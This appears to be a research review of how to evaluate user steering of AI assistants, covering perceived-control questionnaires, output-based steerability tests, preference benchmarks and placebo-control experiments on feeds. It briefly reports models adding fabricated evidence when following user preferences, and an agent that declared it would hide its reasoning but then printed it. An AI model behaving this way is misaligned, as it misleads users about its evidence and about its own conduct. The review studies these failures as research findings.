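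| Measure | Median, baseline | Median, FENCE | People who scored FENCE higher / lower | p-value, corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 / 1 | 0.028 |
| Trust | 3 | 4 | 10 / 2 | 0.036 |
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 / 3 | 0.038 |
| Mental effort | 4 | 3 | 2 / 7 | 0.288 |

The separate scores help explain why people preferred FENCE. Interpretability improved most clearly, especially people's understanding of why the app had or had not saved something. Mental effort did not fall significantly. People said in interviews that they no longer had to keep watching what the app remembered, but now had to choose categories and decide when to override the filter. Xu and colleagues could not have told from a single overall rating whether people liked FENCE because it saved them work or because it made sense to them.

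With 15 people, though, the study can't establish that interpretability and trust are separate reactions. Both rose, perhaps just because people liked the new version. The study also had no scale for perceived control, even though observation showed that most participants failed to find the control. Some who typed a request to forget may have felt entirely in control, particularly if the assistant agreed.

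The trust scores also don't show that the filter is reliable. Participants gave them after using FENCE on a single prepared disclosure. In a separate test on 1,300 messages, the model that FENCE uses caught about 82 percent of the sensitive categories the researchers had identified. Over months of use, the filter would probably miss some sensitive conversations, and the user might never find out.

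### From ResQue to chatbots

Researchers began adapting ResQue to conversation before ChatGPT existed. The best-known result, *CRS-Que* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), keeps ResQue's four layers and adds qualities of the conversation to the first two, such as whether the system understands the user and how human it seems. Jin, Chen and colleagues tested it on two conversational recommenders, one for exploring music and one for buying a mobile phone. *Navigating User Experience of ChatGPT-based Conversational Recommender Systems* (2024) uses the same layers to describe the evaluation of recommenders that run on ChatGPT.

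An earlier version, which Jin, Chen and colleagues published in *Key Qualities of Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021), shows in detail what happened to ResQue's statements. It has 19 constructs and 37 statements. Seven of the constructs concern the conversation:

- Attentiveness, understanding, adaptability and response quality are in the layer of perceived qualities.
- Rapport, engagingness and humanness are in the layer of beliefs.

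Adaptability is the closest of these to steering. Its statements include "The music chatbot adapts continuously to my preferences."

To test this version, Jin and colleagues recruited 265 people to find five favourite songs with a music chatbot linked to their Spotify accounts. They kept 173 after excluding those who took far too long or failed attention checks. The figures they could calculate are good, with Cronbach's alpha ranging from 0.78 to 0.93 and the average variance extracted from 0.56 to 0.80. The structural equation model's comparative fit index of 0.923 is acceptable, though lower than ResQue's.

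But those reliability figures cover only the seven constructs that have several statements, which don't include control, transparency or trust. Jin and colleagues usually kept just one statement for any construct that had fewer than three left after their revisions, so each of these three is measured by a single answer, and no one can calculate the consistency of a single answer. The study is good evidence that people answer consistently about rapport or novelty, but it gives much less support for carrying over the three scales that matter most for steering.

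The control statement also became harder to interpret. In ResQue it was "I feel in control of modifying my taste profile." In the chatbot version it became "I feel in control of modifying my taste using this music chatbot." Without the word "profile", a literal reader would be rating whether the chatbot lets them change what they like. Most people probably guessed at the intended meaning, but their guesses may have differed.

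Control seems to matter more in this model than in ResQue's. People who felt that the chatbot understood them and adapted to them also felt more in control. Control in turn led to trust, and trust to the intention to use the chatbot again. ResQue's model had no direct path from control to trust. Jin and colleagues suggest that talking is a freer and more natural way to direct a system, which may increase trust. If they are right, control should matter at least as much for assistants, where users can type any request. However, this was again a one-off survey, and it measured control and trust with only one statement each.

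### Whether anyone else can answer for the user

Questionnaires are slow and expensive, so researchers often look for ways to fill them in without the user. Müller, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Yearning for Better Metrics*, had language models apply CRS-Que to more than 10,000 conversations about films. If this worked for control and transparency, a company could score every conversation its assistant has without surveying users.

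For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) hired 124 crowd workers to read film conversations from the same collection, imagine themselves as the person looking for a film, and rate 18 qualities from CRS-Que. The workers produced 1,053 sets of ratings for 200 conversations, about five per conversation.

Only about 22 percent of the variation in individual ratings of control came from differences between the conversations. The rest came from differences in how strict the raters were and from noise. Averaging across about five raters raised the reliability to 0.59, which is moderate. The reliability for transparency was similar, at 0.60.

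The raters also had trouble telling the qualities apart. Their scores for trust rose and fell with those for satisfaction and for the intention to use the system or buy something. They did not distinguish control from adaptability and attentiveness, or transparency from accuracy and usefulness. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a general impression of the conversation influences every rating. They recommend that outside raters score a few qualities, such as satisfaction and usefulness, and that researchers treat a language model as one more fallible rater.

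This supports asking users themselves, since a transcript can't show whether someone knew that a memory page existed or understood what it would change. But the test was hard because the conversations were between two people and had no settings to edit. The test also doesn't show whether users would distinguish control from trust any better than the crowd workers did.

Users know whether they feel that they understood a control, but they can be wrong about whether they did. An evaluator can check their understanding by asking them to predict what deleting a chat will do and comparing the prediction with what actually happens.

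### Frameworks for language models

Only two of the 23 studies in the 2025 review used recommenders based on large language models, and neither used an established questionnaire. *HELM* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a framework for evaluating these recommenders on five dimensions: how well the system identifies what the user wants, the quality of its explanations, how natural the conversation is, trust and transparency, and fairness and diversity. Twelve specialists in film, books and food rated five recommenders, three of them based on language models, in 847 scripted scenarios.

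Mehta's argument against single scores resembles the argument for ResQue. GPT-4 scored 4.35 out of 5 for natural conversation but only 3.12 for fairness and diversity, partly because it kept recommending items that were already popular. A developer would need to improve fairness and diversity but could leave the conversation as it is. HELM also combines its five dimensions into an overall score, which was a respectable 3.91 for GPT-4.

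HELM is worse than ResQue for evaluating steering. It combines trust and transparency, so it would have obscured the robot's problem in the film study. Mehta mentions controllability among the qualities that earlier research considered critical, but none of HELM's 20 constructs measures it. The scenarios were scripted, and no users edited anything. The reported agreement between the specialists also deserves some caution. Each of them rated at most 80 scenarios, for a maximum of 960 ratings, so no more than 113 of the 847 scenarios can have had a second rater.

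In HELM's most useful result for assistants, the specialists gave GPT-4's explanations 4.02 out of 5 for faithfulness, meaning that they seemed to reflect the real reasons for a recommendation without inventing anything. An automatic check against information about the items found factual errors in 18.3 percent of them. A simpler recommender that filled in fixed templates was 97.1 percent accurate, but its explanations scored only 3.78. The trained raters evidently preferred fluency to accuracy, and users probably would too. A high transparency score for an assistant that writes well may therefore mean only that its explanations are pleasant to read.

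### What people want to see and what they want to change

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, studied system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Users normally can't edit these prompts, which take precedence over what users write, and most companies keep them secret. Neumann and colleagues sorted the contents of 1,309 system prompts into seven topics, such as the assistant's role, communication style and safety rules. They then showed examples to 109 people and asked for their views.

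The survey dealt with transparency and influence in separate stages. Participants overwhelmingly wanted system prompts to be more transparent, and they also wanted ways to control them. Their views of what made control meaningful varied with the part of the assistant's behaviour in question. The separation matters in practice because publishing a system prompt would satisfy people who wanted to see it without helping those who wanted to change it.

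These answers are about what people want, so they can't show whether a perceived-control scale works for people using an assistant. But system prompts create a case where the separate scales would help. Suppose a user saves an instruction to give blunt medical opinions, and a hidden safety rule overrides it. The user may rate control as low even though the instructions box is easy to find and saved the text correctly. If the same user also reports not understanding why the assistant answered as it did, the company has a reason to tell people about the limit instead of redesigning the box.

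### Recommending and assisting

The first objection is that a recommender picks from a catalogue, while an assistant composes new text and may also act for the user. Recommender researchers wrote their questionnaire statements for people looking at a list of songs or products. Those statements may mean little to someone whose assistant has just drafted a letter to their landlord.

The objection is clearly right for some statements. "I am confident I will like the items recommended to me" has no sensible equivalent for the letter, because there are no items to like. Statements about discovering new songs or intending to buy something have the same problem, as does the complaint that TasteWeights restricted people's choice of music. Some of ResQue was already obsolete for chatbots that recommend items. Jin and colleagues dropped diversity because a chatbot usually recommends one item at a time.

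Statements about what the system knows, and about changing it, survive much better. They refer to a profile or a setting, which an assistant also has. Three of ResQue's statements could become:

| Construct | ResQue | Rewritten for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "I feel in control of modifying my taste profile." | "I feel in control of changing what this assistant remembers about me." |
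| Transparency | "I understood why the items were recommended to me." | "I understood why the assistant gave me this answer." |
| Trust | "The recommender can be trusted." | "I can rely on this assistant to stop using something after I delete it." |

The control statement can be adapted by changing little more than its object. Users should rate the transparency statement right after a particular answer, because an assistant may use a memory for one reply and nothing personal for the next. Someone rating the whole product would have to average over hundreds of answers with different causes.

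The trust statement needs the most revision. People use a film recommender for one thing, so they have a fair idea of what it means to trust it. They may trust an assistant to fix a spreadsheet but not to keep a diagnosis private, and a general statement would mix the two. A narrower statement would follow Xu and colleagues, who limited their trust statements to memory management. Its scores would not be comparable with ResQue's trust scores, but this matters little because those mostly measured whether the suggestions looked good.

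ResQue's reliability figures were calculated using the original wording and users of shopping and media sites, so they don't apply to any of these rewritten statements. Evaluators would need several statements for each construct and a new sample of assistant users, and would have to recalculate the loadings.

Acting for the user raises a harder problem than composing text. A user can ignore a recommender's bad suggestion, but an assistant that files email or places orders may act before the user has looked. In *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (Sreedhar, Kaul and Chilton, 2026), eight people reshaped an email assistant over three days by describing what they wanted in plain language. They could add categories, interface elements and whole workflows. Some of these additions didn't behave as the participants had intended, and some filtered out messages that they had not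 meant to filter.

Someone who has just created such a filter may feel very in control. But the filter acts on messages that haven't arrived yet, and if it hides the wrong one, the user may not know. Sreedhar and colleagues found that people dealt with this risk by monitoring their features, refining them and trusting them selectively. Evaluators should therefore ask about control again after some days of use, when people have had time to notice mistakes.

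A questionnaire for assistants would also need some statements that ResQue lacks, such as "I could undo what the assistant did for me." A recommender hardly needs this one, because users can ignore suggestions they don't want. For an assistant that can send emails, whether users can undo its actions may matter more than how easy the settings page is to use.

So the objection applies to some of ResQue but mostly not to its statements about control, which still don't cover what the system does with an edit. One person who tried FENCE proposed checking this more directly by opening a new chat and asking the assistant about both an ordinary conversation and a protected one.

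## The case for testing whether instructions and preferences change the output

To test whether an instruction or preference affects the output, the user changes it and compares what the assistant does next with what it does without the change. This requires no questionnaire. People who would evaluate all steering this way regard steerability as a property of the system, like a car's braking distance. Drivers' confidence in their brakes matters, but engineers measure braking distance on a track, not by surveying drivers.

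The best argument for testing is that measuring an instruction's actual influence requires comparing the outputs with and without it, and a user normally sees only one of them. Rewording a questionnaire can't change that, but an evaluator can get the other output in seconds by sending the same request without the instruction. The evaluator can also test requests that few people make, and repeat the tests whenever the company releases a new model. A placebo control, which has no effect on the output, would fail such a test immediately, even if users rated it highly.

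### Steering as movement between points

A yes-or-no check is enough for an instruction such as "always give me vegetarian recipes". But many instructions ask for a change of degree, such as a slightly more formal letter, and the assistant can change too little, change too much or also change something the user didn't ask it to. To handle this, *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) treats a request as a movement from one point to another.

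The task Chang and colleagues use is rewriting a text. Fixed formulas score every text on four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Reading difficulty, for example, is a school grade that rises with words per sentence and syllables per word. Chang and colleagues rescale each attribute to run from 0 to 1, with 0 and 1 marking very low and very high values in a collection of 8,303 texts. For reading difficulty, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9. Each text's four scores are its coordinates in what they call a goal-space.

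The method compares three points: the source text (z₀), the user's goal (z\*) and the model's output (ẑ). The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the output:

steering error = ‖z\* − ẑ‖

Chang and colleagues then draw a line from the source to the goal and split the error into two parts. The part along the line is miscalibration, meaning too much or too little of the requested change. The part at right angles to the line is a side effect, which they call orthogonality. They divide the first by the size of the requested change and the second by the distance the text actually moved:

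miscalibration = (error along the line) / ‖z\* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (error at right angles to the line) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

In an invented example, a text is scored on reading difficulty and formality, and starts at (0.3, 0.4). The user wants to raise its reading difficulty from about a sixth-grade to a tenth-grade level without making it more formal, so the goal is (0.7, 0.4). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.8).

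steering error = √(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41

miscalibration = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

orthogonality = 0.4 / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The model achieved three quarters of the requested difficulty, a respectable result, but it also made the text much more formal. An evaluator who checked only whether the text became harder would count this as a success and miss the change in formality.

In the main test, Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news stories, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps and set 32 goals for each. Every goal changed three of the four attributes, chosen at random, so that unusual combinations such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones. The prompts named the attributes to change, adding "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1-mini and o3-mini, several versions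 of Meta's Llama 3, and smaller models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. All are old now, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

GPT-4.1 had a median steering error of 0.429 and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing goal levels at random. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects hardly improved with size. The best median orthogonality, which measures these side effects, was 0.718, so the text moved about as far off the requested direction as along it.

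That figure somewhat overstates the side effects. Suppose a user asks for equal increases in length and formality and gets only the increase in length. The model has made no unrequested change, but the formula gives an orthogonality of 0.71 because the two increases are not in the requested proportion. Some of the high scores therefore reflect requests that the model only partly carried out.

Chang and colleagues have cleaner evidence. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B to make texts harder to read, without mentioning formality, it tended to make them more formal too. Its median error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. Someone who needs a formal letter in simple words would therefore get a worse result than someone who wants a formal and difficult one. Telling a model to change nothing else did not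 solve the problem.

Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for reducing its steering error on these two attributes, and the mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Nearly all of the gain came from miscalibration, which fell from 0.986 to 0.294, while orthogonality, the measure of side effects, went from 0.147 to 0.160. Before training, the model had returned the text unchanged in 13 percent of cases, which avoids side effects but makes none of the requested changes. When they rewarded it only for avoiding side effects, orthogonality dropped to 0.025 and miscalibration rose to 1.463. Evaluators need both measures because a model can do well on either one while ignoring the user.

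### Outputs that people can't reach

Chang and colleagues generated their prompts from a template, so no person did any steering. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, had people write the prompts and still scored the output. They distinguish two reasons why a user may be disappointed. The model may be unable to produce what the user wants, or it may be able to produce it while the user can't get it to:

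shortfall = (best possible output − best output the model can produce) + (best output the model can produce − output the user got)

The terms stand for how much the user values each output. Vafa and colleagues call the second bracket the steerability gap. To measure it alone, they showed each participant an image that a model had generated and gave them five attempts to make the same model reproduce it. The model had already produced the image, so a participant's failure to get close could not be due to the model being unable to produce it.

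The study covered 10 image models, 277 participants and 554 target images. Raters who had not done the steering found 60 percent of the attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10 percent. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Vafa and colleagues also gave a language model each participant's first prompt, without showing it either image, and had it write variations. With the same number of attempts, it achieved 52 percent of the participants' improvement, so about half of the apparent learning could have come from trying different wordings.

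In a smaller version with language models, 62 people tried to turn a news headline into a target headline with a distinctive style. Raters were very satisfied with 15 percent of the results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 21 percent of those from Gemini 1.5 Flash, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B in between. The last of five attempts was closer to the target than the first in 59 percent of comparisons for Claude and 40 to 45 percent for the others. Overall it was closer in 47 percent, so the last attempt was on the whole no better than the first.

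This task was harder than most everyday steering, because participants could not use any word from the target headline unless it was also in the original, and few users want one exact sentence or image. The failure rates therefore probably overstate how often ordinary requests fail. The method's results are more useful for comparing controls on the same model. In a further study with 500 people, some participants rewrote their prompts, while others chose between variations of the image that the system suggested. The last image was better than the first 54.7 percent of the time with rewriting and 74.2 percent of the time with the best version of the suggestions. A company could use this kind of test to choose between two designs for a control without asking anyone how much in control they felt.

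### Stored preferences in the wrong situation

A prompt applies to the request in front of the user. A stored preference also applies to later requests, and it won't suit all of them. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Each pair has the same stored preference and request, but the circumstances differ. In one pair, someone who will drink coffee only if it is single-origin and poured by hand asks what to buy at a market stall. They have plenty of credit on their wristband in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. The preference should guide the answer only in the first situation.

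Each model received 16 stored memories, including the relevant one. It first chose one of four ready-made replies, then wrote its own in a separate test. The figures below are percentages of pairs.

| Model | Right choice in both situations | Suitable written answer in both | Preference used in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 10.6 | 83.6 |
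| GLM-5.3 | 58.4 | 5.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 13.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1 | 12.7 | 81.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

The two tests use different scoring rules, so the first two columns aren't directly comparable. Still, the models chose suitable replies more reliably than they wrote them. When given the list, Claude Opus 5 picked the cheap house coffee for the user who was short of credit. When it wrote its own reply, it told the same user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

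Lu and colleagues also ran the written test without the stored memories. This comparison defines actual influence, although they removed all the memories at once instead of a single edit. They scored how much each answer relied on the preference, from 0 to 100. When the preference suited the situation, GPT-6 Astra averaged 78.3 with the memories and 11.4 without them, an influence of about 67 points. When it didn't, the averages were 67.4 and 11.3, an influence of 56 points. For GLM-5.3, the influence was 71 points when the preference suited the situation and 68 when it didn't.

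An evaluator who wanted as much influence as possible would be delighted with these memories. The second figure in each pair is the problem, since it should be close to zero. Lu and colleagues therefore use a measure they call selectivity:

selectivity = use of the preference where it fits − use of the preference where it doesn't

An assistant that always follows the preference scores zero, as does one that never follows it. GPT-6 Astra's written answers score about 11 out of 100. A stricter prompt, which distinguished between a preference being true and being relevant, raised Astra's share of pairs with two suitable answers from 17.9 to 26.8 percent. With that prompt, Astra still used the preference in both situations in 54 percent of pairs.

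*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) had already found the same weakness in older models and compared them with people. Its benchmark paired a preference with a request, and the task was to decide whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. For example, a liking for music with a strong rhythm is no help when someone asks for audio to fall asleep to. When the preference should have been ignored, people chose correctly 86 percent of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38 percent, GPT-4.1 28 percent, GPT-5 12 percent and Qwen2.5-7B 6 percent.

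When the preference should have dominated, GPT-4.1 was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for people. It would have scored nearly full marks on a benchmark with only such cases. Feng and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, because the smallest model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score. The answers that models wrote rarely had too little personalisation. The common errors were limiting the answer to what the user already liked and adding suggestions based on those likes when the user did not need them.

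### Preferences that an agent has to act on

When assistants operate a phone or send messages, mistakes about a user's preferences can be harder to undo. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a simulated iPhone belonging to an invented user, Jordan Avery, whose history contains 3,051 events. The 130 tasks leave out details that the model must infer from this history or ask about. If Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the model can find the restaurant in the history but must ask Jordan for the time and the number of guests.

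| Model | Tasks fully correct (%) | Required actions completed (%) | Personal choices correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 78.6 | 60.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 77.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 54.4 |

The agents mostly took the kind of action the user wanted but often got the user's personal choices wrong. Eleven of the tasks come close to testing steering directly, because the user's current instruction contradicts an old habit. For example, a user who usually takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium one for a special trip. The models' average score for personal choices was lower on these tasks than on the whole benchmark, but they completed the required actions about as well. Eleven tasks are too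 few to estimate how often a habit overrides an instruction.

Agents also rarely asked questions. The best of them obtained only about 44 percent of the details that Jordan alone could supply. One agent booking a round trip accepted the app's prefilled dates without asking. Ning and colleagues then made Claude Sonnet 5 ask its questions before starting a task. It completed 53.8 percent of tasks fully correctly, up from 39.2 percent, but more than half of its questions were now unnecessary or repeated. Questions give users another chance to steer, but they also take time and patience, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

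*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines preferences about how the assistant behaves, such as how long its replies are and whether it seeks approval before acting. Its benchmark, from October 2026, has four simulated users with personalities taken from characters in American television comedies. Over 99 sessions, these users reveal their preferences only by reacting to what the assistant does. The assistant then chooses a setting for each of 14 preferences, once for work and once for personal life. Random choices would be right 45.2 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the four users.

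| Model | No memory | Notes file | Told the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.4 | 58.0 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.7 | 62.5 | 99.7 |
| HY4-Preview | 48.2 | 58.9 | 99.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.3 | 57.4 | 98.2 |

The notes file is a running summary that the agent rereads in full at each step. Three other memory systems, which search for relevant passages, did no better than having no memory. In two cases that Li and colleagues examined closely, these systems had stored the user's objection but didn't retrieve it when the agent had to decide.

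Agents with the notes file sometimes applied a preference to the wrong part of the user's life. One user asked the agent, in a personal conversation, to handle one task at a time, and the agent then did the same at work, where the user wanted something else. When a preference differed between work and home, agents with the file got it right in both settings in 14.4 percent of cases, compared with 21.8 percent for agents with no memory.

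In the last column, the agent received the correct preference just before it had to choose, much as it would from a saved instruction. It nearly always chose the right setting but did not always act on it. For five of the settings, including terse replies and hidden reasoning, only 60 percent of replies complied well after a correct choice, compared with 95 percent for the other 25 settings. One agent chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. This strongly supports testing output, because an evaluator who asked the agent to state the user's preference would have got the right answer but learned little about whether the agent would follow it.

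### Costs and limits of compliance

Following a preference can also damage the rest of an answer. In *ProcessPrefBench*, Yang and Liu (2026) used real conversations between two knowledge workers and an AI assistant. In one, a user objected to a breakdown of a product's market share and asked instead who used the product and how. Yang and Liu gave DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen-Max and GPT-4o later tasks from the same user, with and without the earlier conversation. When the models had the conversation, their scores for following the user's preferences rose by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the share of answers with fabricated evidence also rose, from 5.8 to 10.1 percent.

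Yang and Liu give examples in which the user's standards called for specific evidence and the model supplied evidence that the task material didn't support. In the goal-space method, this is a side effect, and a far worse one than unwanted formality. The user might not notice it, since the answer looks more like what they asked for. The study covers only 66 cases from two people, so the size of the increase may not hold elsewhere.

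Other instructions should have little or no effect. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In the October 2026 revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value, within firm boundaries that the company sets. In the "Stay in bounds" section of an earlier edition, OpenAI explained why its models should refuse some requests from users and developers.

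Suppose a user saves the instruction "never add safety warnings". The assistant leaves them out of a pancake recipe but keeps one in an answer about mixing cleaning products. An evaluator who averaged the two results would find that the instruction had a moderate effect and might report that the control was faulty, even though it worked as the provider intended. Evaluators should decide before the test which responses the instruction ought to change, and count justified refusals to follow it separately, because otherwise a company could raise its steerability score by removing safeguards.

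### Tests without the user

To decide what an instruction should change, evaluators must decide what the user meant, and most of these tests involved no real user. Language models wrote PairPref's situations, checked them and judged the written answers. The judge counted Claude's advice to skip the urn as a failure, but a person who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well agree with it. Lu and colleagues also left out answers that offered one option for each situation, such as one for when the user is alone and another for when they have company, although many users would find such answers helpful.

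Fixed formulas avoid the judge, but their scores can be just as far from a reader's view. After training, Chang and colleagues' model made one news text less formal by filling it with slang. The slang lengthened the sentences, so the text's reading difficulty score rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6, which counted as a side effect. Few readers would call the new version harder in the sense that a user worried about difficulty means.

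Researchers have checked their automated judges against people, often with good results. In iPrefBench, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7 percent of individual criteria, and 96.6 percent of the simulated user's replies matched the information it was supposed to have. These checks show that a language model can apply the criteria much as a person would, but not that the criteria match what a user wanted, because a simulated user like Jordan Avery has no real preferences. Yang and Liu came closer to testing that by having the two workers identify the preferences in their own conversations and decide which later tasks each should affect. This takes a lot of each person's time, which helps explain why there were only two. Their automated judge also agreed with the human raters less than the raters agreed with each other.

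Defenders of output tests can reply that evaluators can answer the most basic question, whether an instruction has any effect, without knowing what the user meant. If an assistant gives the same range of answers with and without an instruction, over many repetitions of requests that the instruction plainly covers, the instruction isn't working. Evaluators need to know the user's intentions only to judge whether a change was the right one. Output tests are therefore most trustworthy when they find no effect. Evaluators can use the same comparison to check whether deleting a memory made a difference.

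Another objection is that a steerable assistant is of little use to someone who can't find or understand the control. Most of these tests start after the preference has reached the model. In Xu and colleagues' study of forgetting, only three of 15 people found the memory page, yet an output test of that page could have given it a perfect score. Even a visible control can be hard to use, as it was for Vafa and colleagues' participants. Their prompts were not the only problem, since raters judged that 54 percent of first prompts described the target image better than the image the model returned.

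Evaluators could meet this objection by starting the test earlier. They could give people a goal, such as getting the assistant to stop bringing up their job, without telling them where the setting is. A week later, they could send the same requests from each person's account and from a copy without that person's changes. Anyone who never found the setting would have an influence of zero, which evaluators could count as a failure without asking how anyone felt. People who found the setting but misunderstood it would also score zero, as would people who used it correctly but whose setting didn't work. To tell these cases apart, evaluators would have to watch people or ask them, as they would in a study that measures both perceived control and actual influence.

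## Whether people can tell a control that works from one that does not

A perceived-control score can show that steering works only if people report less control when it doesn't. Researchers can test this by building two versions of the same control, secretly disconnecting one, and comparing how people rate them. Unless the ratings differ, the score provides little or no information about actual influence. The main experiments of this kind used social media feeds.

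### A slider that only shuffles

Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues ran two studies, one with interviews and one online, for *The illusion of control* (2018). People browsed a Twitter feed with no slider, a working slider for the popularity of the posts, or a fake one that put the posts in random order. They were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. The fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with no slider.

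When the feed didn't match what people expected, they often took responsibility, whether the slider worked or was random. Someone who blames their own use of a control has little reason to rate it low. Vaccaro and colleagues also asked how people managed their real feeds. The platforms' own controls made little difference to satisfaction, and people often scrolled quickly past what they didn't want.

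The effect nearly disappeared in a larger test by a team that again included Vaccaro. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. The participants came from a panel that samples US households at random. They picked topics such as sports or news for their feed, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of five conditions.

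| Condition | Order of the feed | People | People who used the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No setting | Newest first | 66 | – |
| No setting | Random | 66 | – |
| Working slider | Newest first until used | 254 | 80 |
| Placebo slider | Newest first until used | 226 | 64 |
| Swap button | Newest first | 150 | 43 |

The working slider had seven positions, each showing posts from one band of popularity, measured by likes. The placebo slider divided the posts into seven random groups and showed a different group at each position. Moving it always changed the feed, but not in the way its label described.

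The conditions were designed to separate four explanations for the 2018 result:

- Expectations: people expect the slider to improve the feed, so after using it they feel in control and are more satisfied.
- Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with good results, so almost any button will please them. The swap button, which only exchanged the first two threads in the feed, tested this.
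- Sovereignty: people like having the option of control, so a slider should please even those who never touch it.
- Randomness: a shuffled feed is more varied and therefore better, so people with a random feed and no setting should be more satisfied too.

Average satisfaction was similar in all five conditions. The largest difference, between the working slider and the random feed with no setting, was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. There was a 96 percent probability that this difference was below 0.45. The placebo slider's advantage over having no slider was even smaller.

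Of the four explanations, only expectations fitted the results. People who used either slider probably felt slightly more in control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 percent, so most of its users still did not feel in control by that standard.

Hsu and colleagues express the effects on felt control as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The odds ratio was 1.3 for using the working slider (plausible range 0.94 to 1.7) and 1.5 for using the placebo slider (0.98 to 2.0). Even these small effects may not be entirely due to the sliders, because people chose whether to use them. Those who expect settings to help may be more likely both to use a slider and to report feeling in control. The researchers adjusted for how far people generally believe they control events in their lives,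 but deliberately didn't measure expectations, because asking about expectations can change them.

The average gain in satisfaction was small partly because fewer than a third of people used the sliders. If the whole 0.13 points came from the 32 percent who used the working slider, they gained about 0.4 points on average. By the same arithmetic, the upper limit of 0.45 corresponds to an average gain of 1.4 points among those who used it, so the main experiment doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one from 2018.

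The follow-up experiments are more informative. Their 123 participants browsed their own Twitter feeds and used the sliders about twice as often. On average, the working slider did not increase satisfaction compared with having no setting, and the upper limit on the gain was 0.43 points. Because 64 percent of participants used the slider, that limit implies a gain of at most about 0.7 points per person who used it.

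Hsu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the larger effect in 2018. The earlier system showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider let people see more posts, even if the slider was random. In the new experiment, they could see more by scrolling. Some of the apparent placebo effect in 2018 may therefore have been a real benefit of seeing more posts, unrelated to sorting by popularity.

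### A small effect and a separate problem

A small placebo effect means that a company probably can't raise its satisfaction scores much by adding a fake slider. But the working slider hardly raised them either. An evaluator needs a working control to score higher than a fake one, and the fake slider scored at least as high on how much control users felt they had.

This result is weaker evidence about people than it first appears. The ranges are wide enough that the working slider could have raised the odds of feeling in control by 60 percent while the placebo did nothing. The researchers also measured felt control with only two statements. One was "I felt in control", and the other, which they reverse-scored, put the feed down to forces beyond the user's control. The answers correlated at only 0.36. Two items with that correlation have a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.53, well below the usual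 minimum of 0.7:

(2 × 0.36) / (1 + 0.36) ≈ 0.53

Nearly half of the variation in the control scores is therefore noise or specific to one of the statements, which makes any real difference between the sliders harder to detect. The two satisfaction statements correlated at 0.66, which gives an alpha of about 0.80.

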